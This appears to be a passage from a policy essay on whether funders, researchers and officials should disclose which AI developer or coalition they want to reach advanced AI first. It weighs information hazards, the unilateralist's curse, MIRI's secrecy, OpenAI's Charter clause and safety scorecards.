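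The preference did contribute to the bad feeling through Anthropic's position on chip exports. Anthropic opposed selling advanced chips to China because it wanted a longer American lead. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell some of them there, and the next month Amodei compared such sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. The administration had other grievances. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators, and the company had opposed the ban on state AI laws and hired several former Biden officials.

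One of them, Tarun Chhabra, nonetheless told the Senate that the Biden administration hadn't acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead. In its May paper, published less than three months after Trump's order, Anthropic praised his efforts to export American AI. By the end of September, Anthropic was back at the White House to sign Trump's voluntary safety accord. Amodei said there that "whoever wins AI, wins," repeating the president's words from two weeks before.

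## What harmful information a stated preference can convey

A statement that provokes nobody can still do harm if someone learns something useful from it. Suppose an engineer at company A says she hopes A reaches advanced AI first because its AI systems now do most of its research. Company B then learns that automated research works, and a foreign intelligence service learns which company to steal from.

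This is an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom set out to list the ways this can happen, without estimating how common or serious they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness. So a statement that fits one of his types could do harm, but someone still has to show that it probably would.

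### How a listener could use it

Drawing attention to public information can still be dangerous, because someone who wants to do harm would otherwise have many possibilities to search through. Suppose six companies have each published a method for getting AI systems to run experiments, and a respected researcher says she wants Company A to lead because its method is far better than the others. A reckless developer that would have tested all six in random order, at a month each, now starts with A's method and gets to it two and a half months sooner on average.

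Naming a famous company without giving a reason reveals much less, since everyone is already watching it. Naming an obscure start-up is riskier, because thieves learn that it may have something worth stealing before it has good security. But clumsy attempts at secrecy also attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If A made an employee delete a post about who should lead, people would wonder what she knew.

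A statement can also reveal private knowledge. Suppose an insider sees A's unpublished results, says publicly that A should lead, and cites them as her reason. B learns that it is further behind than it thought and cuts its safety testing to catch up, like a team in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. She doesn't have to give technical details. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to succeed in copying it.

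The harm from this depends on when B would have found out anyway. Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to keep its weapons secret once they are more than about a generation ahead of its enemy's. If AI is similar, and B would have learned of A's progress a month later from A's next release, the insider has given B one extra month.

The last relevant type is signalling, where listeners learn something about the speaker. Unlike the other two hazards, it gets worse when careful people stay silent. In Bostrom's example, serious academics avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks, so important questions go unstudied. Something similar could happen with leadership preferences. If most people who name a favourite company own shares in it or work there, listeners will treat any such statement as a sign of loyalty. A neutral researcher who has carefully compared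 A with B may then keep her conclusion to herself, and the public will hear comparisons only from people with a stake in the answer.

### The preference and the reasons for it

B learns nothing about A if a journalist with no inside knowledge says "I hope A leads," but may learn a good deal if A's head of research says it.

Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has secretly automated most of its research. The chance that A's head of research would say publicly that A should lead is 90% if A has done this and 30% if it hasn't. If she says it, B should raise its estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. The journalist is equally likely to say it in either case, so hearing it from the journalist should leave B's estimate at 20%.

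B learns something because the head of research is more likely to speak up when she has good news. If she had said the same thing every year whatever the results, B could ignore it. A sudden change of mind is more revealing. An insider can therefore protect her company's secrets by stating her preference before she learns them and not publicly revising it after each new result. But people may then keep relying on an opinion she no longer holds.

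| Statement | What B learns from an outsider | What B learns from an insider at A |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope A leads" | Nothing about A | Perhaps that A's internal results are good |
| "I hope A leads, because it lets outsiders test its models" | A public fact | The same public fact |
| "I hope A leads, because it is months ahead in automated research" | A guess | A secret that B can act on |

The reasons that are riskiest to disclose concern what a company's systems can do and how well it protects them. To hold someone accountable for a strategic bet, people mostly need other information, such as whether a company keeps its promises or lets outside testers finish their work. The hypothetical foundation that preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, for instance, gave its forecasts about testing and a treaty without revealing anything secret.

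Sometimes the reason for a preference can't be explained without revealing harmful information. A foundation might prefer A because of a confidential safety technique that would also make AI systems more capable. It can still say that it prefers A and that part of the reason is confidential, but critics won't be able to check that part.

### Endorsements that create the lead they favour

A trusted person's endorsement may help a company get ahead. Suppose companies A and B are level when a famous safety researcher says that A should get there first. Twenty engineers choose A over B, an investor follows them, and a senator who wants to support the safest company starts helping A. A year later A is ahead, and the researcher seems to have predicted a result that her endorsement helped cause.

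The engineers learned a true fact, that a person they respect prefers A, but they may also have been reacting to one another. An engineer who wants careful colleagues will join A if she expects other careful people to join it, even if she finds the researcher's reasons weak. Bostrom's definition excludes harm caused by using words to perform an act, as when a dictator orders an invasion. An endorsement from a large funder can come close to such an act, because applicants may treat it as an instruction.

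The effect also depends on where the engineers come from. If they leave B for A, A's lead grows but the number of people in the race stays the same. If they would otherwise have worked on medicine, the endorsement has sped up the race, which the researcher may not have wanted.

Some historical evidence suggests that a famous name helps. Szilárd wanted Einstein's name on their 1939 warning to Roosevelt because the president would pay attention to it. Einstein's name got the subject a hearing, but the committee that Roosevelt set up started with only \$6,000 for experiments. It took technical evidence to bring in the large sums, and the full American programme came in 1942, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

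The evidence about AI researchers is anecdotal. Amodei says that some recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices, and Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because of its statements about China. Both cases suggest that what a company says and does can affect where researchers work, but neither shows how many would be swayed by an outsider's endorsement. One could compare applications to A and B before and after an endorsement, though other news about the companies would make the result hard to interpret.

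### When several people know the same secret

If several people know a secret, the one who worries least about revealing it decides whether it stays secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, everyone wants what is best for all, but each person separately estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and any of them can take it alone.

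Suppose four researchers know that A has automated most of its research, and each is considering giving this as her public reason for wanting A to lead. The true value of revealing it is −1, where negative numbers mean harm. The researchers estimate it at −1.8, −1.4, −0.9 and +0.2. Their average is almost exactly right, but the fourth thinks disclosure would do good, so she reveals it, and the others can't undo the disclosure.

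If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each researcher has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that disclosure would do good. The chance that at least one of the four makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With ten researchers it is 82%.

The four could agree to follow a majority vote. A wrong disclosure would then require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1.4%. If they can't safely discuss the matter, each can set a higher threshold for speaking. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should speak if her estimate is above 0, but each of four people should speak only if hers is above 1. That would cut the chance of a wrong disclosure in this example from 50% to about 9%.

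The curse also works in reverse when any one of four managers can stop an employee from speaking, because the most frightened manager then decides. In the same model, the managers have a 50% chance of blocking a disclosure with a true value of +1.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which someone revealed a secret because of a preference about which country should get a technology first. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

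This argument for caution is much weaker for opinions that people have already guessed. If everyone assumes that A's employees want A to win, an employee who misjudges the harm of saying so can do little damage. In the model, an action also has the same value whoever takes it. That is roughly true of revealing a technical secret, which is equally useful to B whoever reveals it, but stating a preference has very different effects depending on whether a new recruit or a director does it.

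There is also a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their advice would have made history better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the verdict on Ellsberg might change if outsiders' views counted.

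"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" acknowledges that more conformity would make things worse in a group that already discourages people from acting alone. Employees who fear for their careers if they speak about the AI race belong to such a group. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a poor reason for them to keep quiet about an opinion, though it is a good reason to consult colleagues before revealing a technical secret.

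### MIRI's closed research

MIRI, the institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work, tried secrecy on a large scale. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain in safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

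Soares explained that it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea for making AI safe will also make it more powerful. The idea might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but will never speed up a calculation, or like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but helped researchers discover the methods that can. He also thought secrecy made research easier. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings that everyone knew were confidential.

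MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. Outside scientists would give it less feedback, recruits would be harder to attract and assess, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work was worth supporting.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had largely failed. Until then, outsiders couldn't easily have told whether MIRI was hiding important discoveries or had few to hide.

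MIRI then turned to public advocacy. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI's new priority was communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about an international agreement to stop. The public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. In 2023, Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was Time magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI chose to be blunt even though several people advised it to be more diplomatic. It said that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but used a "watered-down version" in public.

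With this change, MIRI mainly moved from work in which it saw a case for secrecy to work that is impossible without publicity. The change doesn't show that MIRI thought it had been wrong to keep research secret. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called candour a good default but didn't say that the 2018 policy had ended. Even in a review of its public work that year, it withheld some details for reasons of "discretion or timing".

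MIRI's reasons for hiding research mostly don't apply to a preference about who should lead. Knowing that someone hopes A leads doesn't help anyone build a more powerful AI. Delaying the release of a research result is useful because it may take years to see where the idea leads, but people need to know about a preference while they can still respond to it. MIRI itself made this distinction. It announced its secrecy policy publicly, and in 2022 Soares openly criticised OpenAI and DeepMind.

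The benefit and the drawback of thinking in private both apply here. A foundation's staff may compare A and B more honestly if they know that nobody will publish their first impressions, but outsiders can't correct mistakes in a comparison they never see.

### Telling a hazard from an excuse

Anyone who wants to hide a favourite can claim that naming it would be dangerous, and that explaining why would be dangerous too. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people who work with secrets gain status and power from their access. Kantrowitz thought that, at least in peacetime, openness would make a country stronger even in purely military terms.

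Someone with a real reason for secrecy can usually outline the danger by saying who would learn what kind of thing and what they might do with it. A warning as vague as "people might misuse it" could justify hiding anything. Critics can examine a more specific warning, such as "a thief would learn which company has a method for making AI research much faster", and it doesn't reveal the method or the company.

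Secrecy should also cover only the information that is dangerous. In the 1970s, staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, figured out how the hydrogen bomb worked and published their findings. They argued that secrecy was letting a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Readers could have judged that argument without learning how to build the bomb. A funder who has to protect A's method can likewise still say that he prefers A. If naming A is also dangerous, he can say that he has a preference without saying which.

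Critics should ask what the people who might misuse the information already know. If B's engineers have learned of A's lead from former employees, keeping it out of the newspapers hides it only from the public. Critics should also check whether the secrecy is one-sided. A company that publishes every test its models win and cites security only when they lose is probably protecting its reputation.

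Most secrets about a race go out of date, so the person keeping one should say when he expects to release it, perhaps when A launches the model. A recipe for a biological weapon may have to stay secret for good. If he can't release the information yet, he can let someone with no stake in the race inspect it confidentially, provided she is free to say publicly that she disagrees with him.

A skilled liar could still invent a plausible danger and choose a friendly inspector, but the tests make easy excuses harder to use. Suppose an executive at A refuses, citing security, to say whether he would prefer A or B to reach advanced AI first. B already assumes he prefers A, so it would learn nothing from his answer, and his excuse fails. An engineer at B might suddenly start to prefer A because she has just found a hole in B's security that thieves could use. She has a better reason not to explain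 her change of mind, but only until B fixes the hole.

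## Options between naming a favourite and saying nothing

A funder who doesn't want to announce "I hope A leads" can publish the standards by which he judges companies. He can also argue for a way of organising AI development instead of for a company, or tell a few people his preference now and everyone else later. Each option gives outsiders something to check while withholding some of the information that might provoke a rival or help a thief. But each can also make him seem candid while he hides his favourite.

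### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated conditions under which it would rather another developer built artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, without naming one. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

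The promise was public, so recruits and donors could hold OpenAI to it, and a careful rival had less reason to rush or to fear losing to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

But OpenAI kept almost every decision for itself. It would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely the rival was to succeed. It never explained whether "assisting" meant lending staff, handing over chips or ending its own training runs. And because the trigger was only what "might" be typical, OpenAI could still treat a rival with a 90% chance of success as an exception. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly criticises the conditional pauses that developers endorsed in 2026 for leaving open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would decide.

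The wording is least helpful in a close race. Suppose OpenAI thinks that it and Anthropic each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't close to building AGI *before* OpenAI does. This was roughly their situation in late 2026, when less than a release cycle separated them. They were also on bad terms, and a promise to help a trustworthy rival does little if the company making it never considers any rival trustworthy. Murgia recalls in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought AI needed a more responsible steward, and that Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photograph in February 2026.

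OpenAI hasn't clearly withdrawn its Charter promise to step aside. In *Our principles*, posted on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote only that he expected periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman didn't mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June. In the same post he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed. Dropping the clause without saying so would have broken that promise.

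By the end of November, Altman and Brockman were describing a different ideal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which many companies, rather than one "sole winner", would succeed under shared safety standards. That would leave OpenAI competing with the careful project it had once promised to assist. The clause therefore seems to remain in writing, with no sign that OpenAI would act on it.

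OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. He didn't think such talks needed an exemption from antitrust law, though two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information about certain threats.

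A new promise to stop competing would carry more legal risk than those talks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down. Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements. It quotes Amodei saying that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman saying that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The suit may fail, but company lawyers will now consider it when they review a draft assist clause.

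### Scorecards that produce a ranking anyway

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Max Tegmark leads, publishes criteria for judging nine developers and lets outside experts apply them. Its July 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven reviewers graded each company in each domain. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only their average scores. The table compares these scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

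| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The institute doesn't say which company should reach advanced AI first, and a C+ is not much of an endorsement. The reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". But readers looking for a company to support can still find one in the ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the weakened commitments and then reported that Anthropic had ranked first.

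The choice of indicators may have affected the ranking. They include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose signatures Tegmark used to sort the safety community into camps. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may also be more open, or answering may simply give reviewers more to reward, but in either case a secretive company with excellent precautions would score badly.

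Critics can avoid the suspicion of choosing convenient criteria by holding a company to terms it has already accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure, and *OpenAI Report Card* grades the company against that agreement a year later. The agreement required one more director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The report card goes beyond the agreement's terms, however, when it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". It grades only OpenAI, so it can't show readers which company to prefer.

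### How to spot a disguised endorsement

A funder who wants a particular contender to win can list that contender's strengths and call them neutral criteria. If his audience notices, he will look both biased and evasive, which is worse than if he had named his favourite.

Readers can test a funder's criteria by replacing them with others that a reasonable person might have chosen and counting how often the winner changes. The institute's index allows a rough version of this test. A funder who published only two of its six domains as his criteria would have 15 possible pairs to choose from. With the reviewers' letter grades converted to points and the two domains weighted equally, Anthropic beats OpenAI on 14 pairs and ties on the other. The funder therefore wouldn't need to choose his criteria carefully to put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

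The ranking of Alibaba and xAI depends on which two criteria a funder chooses. Alibaba scores higher on eight pairs, xAI on five, and they tie on two. A funder who prefers xAI can get that result by publishing risk assessment and safety frameworks as the criteria, and one who prefers Alibaba can choose current harms and governance. Either funder should have to explain the choice.

This test can't find a bias in the whole list, or in the grades, because the same institute and reviewers supplied both. So critics should also ask the funder to write down what A would have to do to lose his support, and then have somebody who prefers B apply those criteria. They should also watch whether the funder changes the criteria when A starts to fail them. Suppose a funder's criteria in January 2026 included a promise to stop if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February. If the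 funder deleted the criterion in March, critics could conclude that he had been backing Anthropic all along.

A standard proposed by a competitor deserves the same treatment. In its November statement, OpenAI suggested basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and published its own progress on that measure. This could favour OpenAI, but it could also stop OpenAI before its rivals if its models crossed a threshold first. To find out which, a regulator would need the same figures from the other companies and would have to check whether another measure ranked the companies differently.

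A funder who already knows which company best meets his criteria can deal with the suspicion more easily by adding a sentence to them: "At present they favour A."

### Preferring an arrangement

People can also say how the world should develop advanced AI without saying who should win. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies build AGI under government rules while people and governments worldwide buy their shares. He intends this to make rivals less hostile. For example, a Chinese state fund could own part of the leading American company, vote at its meetings and share its profits, which would lower China's enmity in the race model. Bostrom thinks this might make rivals' own projects smaller or less urgent, but he doesn't expect America's rivals to give them up.

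Bostrom calls his model geographically neutral, but his detailed example has an American company, AGI Corp. Governments could help it reach advanced AI first, with a big lead, by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. AGI Corp could also buy those competitors, with the American government agreeing not to enforce antitrust law. This version has a favourite once somebody chooses the company. Bostrom doesn't favour it over a version with several companies, or the reverse. The version with several companies would drop the special help and look much like today's industry. It suits the companies already in front, particularly as he offers the model partly as a reason not to nationalise them.

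The model also favours people who can afford shares. Bostrom defends it by arguing that ownership of a nationalised American project would be even more unequal. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a nationalised American project, even if all Americans had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none.

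Bostrom's figure for shares doesn't allow for unequal votes, although his example has classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But nobody can tell whom the arrangement favours until its supporters say how they would divide the votes.

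Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging Western AGI development into a single project with leaving several projects to compete. The research group's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good. With no Western competitors left, fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and a small group could more easily seize permanent control. Forethought stresses that it is very unsure and would rather people worked on making either outcome go well.

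Both outcomes, one project or several, are Western. A minister who says "several projects, not one" leaves out China and favours the few firms big enough to run a project, even though she names no company. If she prefers a single project, she favours whoever would control it. Forethought expects the American government to be closely involved in such a project.

Forethought says it could be wrong if, for example, only a merged project could keep thieves out, regulation could not restrain competing Western companies, or China would not speed up in response to a merger. Readers can investigate each of these possibilities without learning any company's secrets, which is an advantage of arguing about arrangements.

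Altman's April principles show how a company can benefit from the arrangement it recommends. He offered a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which power is spread among the people, and he preferred the second. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he left out a third possibility, a range of competing providers. OpenAI could put AI in everybody's hands and still be the company that supplies it, although its November statement did endorse having many successful companies. It helps to ask who would be in charge at the start under any such proposal.

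### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

A funder can tell his own board which company he prefers and why. This makes him somewhat accountable, because the board can overrule him, and it avoids provoking rivals, who needn't hear about it. This arrangement doesn't work if the directors share his interests. *OpenAI Report Card* says that nine of the OpenAI foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to keep to its mission. Habryka's small group of trusted people could have the same weakness.

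A foundation could show an outside auditor its private reasons for backing A, and the auditor could say publicly whether the grants were consistent with them. So far this is only a proposal, but OpenAI has a related arrangement. On 16 November 2026 it began letting staff from four other organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, resolving disputes and when assessors may publish. These assessors don't examine anyone's preference about who should lead, but a foundation could use similar rules for its auditor. The proposal's weak point is that the foundation could choose an auditor who wants to be hired again.

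Officials can tell legislators in confidence which contender they favour. But Bostrom notes that even the few congressional leaders who knew of the Manhattan Project learned very little about it. Harry Truman, the vice-president, didn't find out about it until after Roosevelt's death. A legislator can't check an official if she knows too little to object, or if she can't share her objections with the colleagues whose votes she needs.

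Someone who expects to be able to speak freely later can write a dated statement now and seal it. Scientists once did this to prove they had made a discovery first. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676, and two years later he revealed the original Latin sentence. Today a funder could run a statement through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can turn back into the original, and publish the code. When the funder releases the statement, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the codes match.

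Someone who seals a preference by publishing it in coded form has to add random characters to the statement before encoding it. Otherwise, because there are only a few leading companies, a rival could work out the code for "I prefer Anthropic", "I prefer OpenAI" and so on, and see which one matched. That person could also cheat by sealing a different statement for every company and later opening only the flattering one. To prevent that, they could lodge a single statement with a lawyer who has instructions to release it on a fixed date. No leadership preference is known to have come out this way, and people who took a job or applied for a grant in the meantime would learn of the preference too late to act on it.

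Surveys can show what a group thinks without revealing how each member answered. In the safety index, for example, readers see the panel's average grade but not whether Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, was the harshest. Individual answers are hard to hide in small groups, though. Six of the reviewers could pool their grades and use the average to work out the seventh's, and if everyone on a team gives the same answer, the total reveals what each person said.

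Randomised response is a survey method that estimates how many people hold a view without revealing who holds it. Suppose 400 employees at A are asked, "Would you rather B reached advanced AI first?" Each secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees prefer B. A manager who sees one "yes" can't tell whether it was the coin. The method raises the margin of error from four percentage points to about ten. No frontier developer's staff are known to have answered such a survey, and the result would embarrass A but wouldn't show why some of its employees preferred B.

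### Three decisions

Suppose a safety researcher is about to join A. She thinks A is somewhat more careful than B, but she would rather nobody built advanced AI. Friends at B send her unpublished work, so she should tell them about the job talks with A as soon as they start, before her friends send more. Her manager at A should know that she would want the company to join a general halt. If few people have heard of her, she doesn't owe the public a statement. If she is well known, she could publish a short note on the day she joins, covering her preference, doubts and shares. That would stop people from reading too much into the move, as Carlsmith's post tried to do.

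Her answer would change if A asked her to tell a legislature that A's safety plan was the best. She would then need to disclose her preference and her shares in the testimony. It would also change if an outside organisation later wanted to hire her to assess B. She should tell the organisation and B about her history, and either wait out a cooling-off period or turn the work down. If she feared losing her job for saying she preferred B, she could reasonably say so in an anonymous survey instead of a public note.

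A foundation that plans to give A \$50 million can't hide the recipient for long, because a grant that large will appear in somebody's accounts. Publishing only its criteria would therefore achieve little. A month before the final vote, it should publish A's name, its comparison of A with B and with work on a treaty, any personal ties to A, and what would make it drop the preference. It should also report how A does on criteria that other people have proposed. If part of its reasoning depends on a security method that A keeps secret, an independent outsider can check that part in confidence.

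Suppose, though, that the money is for safety research that A will publish for everyone, and that the foundation would have given B the same amount for the same work. Then the foundation has no leadership preference to disclose, and it should say so. If it also pays an organisation that tests B's models, it should tell B and the testers before it pays A, and let somebody else decide whether to renew the testers' funding. If the foundation has good evidence that B would cut its testing on hearing the news, it could seal its explanation and release it after B's next model comes out, but a vague fear that B might be upset wouldn't justify the delay.

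A government adviser wants a coalition of democracies to reach advanced AI before China or any other country acting alone. She should disclose this preference to her minister in writing before giving any advice, along with her past employers and investments. A legislative committee should hear her preference in closed session before the government commits money or changes its export rules, while the committee can still say no. When the government announces the policy, it should say who may join the coalition, on what terms, and what the coalition promises countries outside it. The adviser can keep her private ranking of the members in a dated memo until the negotiations are over.

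The terms of membership need the same test as a funder's criteria. China could qualify under "any country that lets inspectors into its data centres", but not under "any democracy" unless its regime changed. If she means to exclude China under its current regime, she should say so openly.

If Beijing already knows about the plan, the closed session protects nothing and the committee should meet in public. If the committee's members own shares in the companies that would benefit, she should ask for a different committee. If her government has reason to think Chinese leaders are still deciding whether to race, it should decide what to offer them before announcing the coalition. One possible offer, included in Bostrom's example, is the right for any single country to buy up to about 20% of the leading company.
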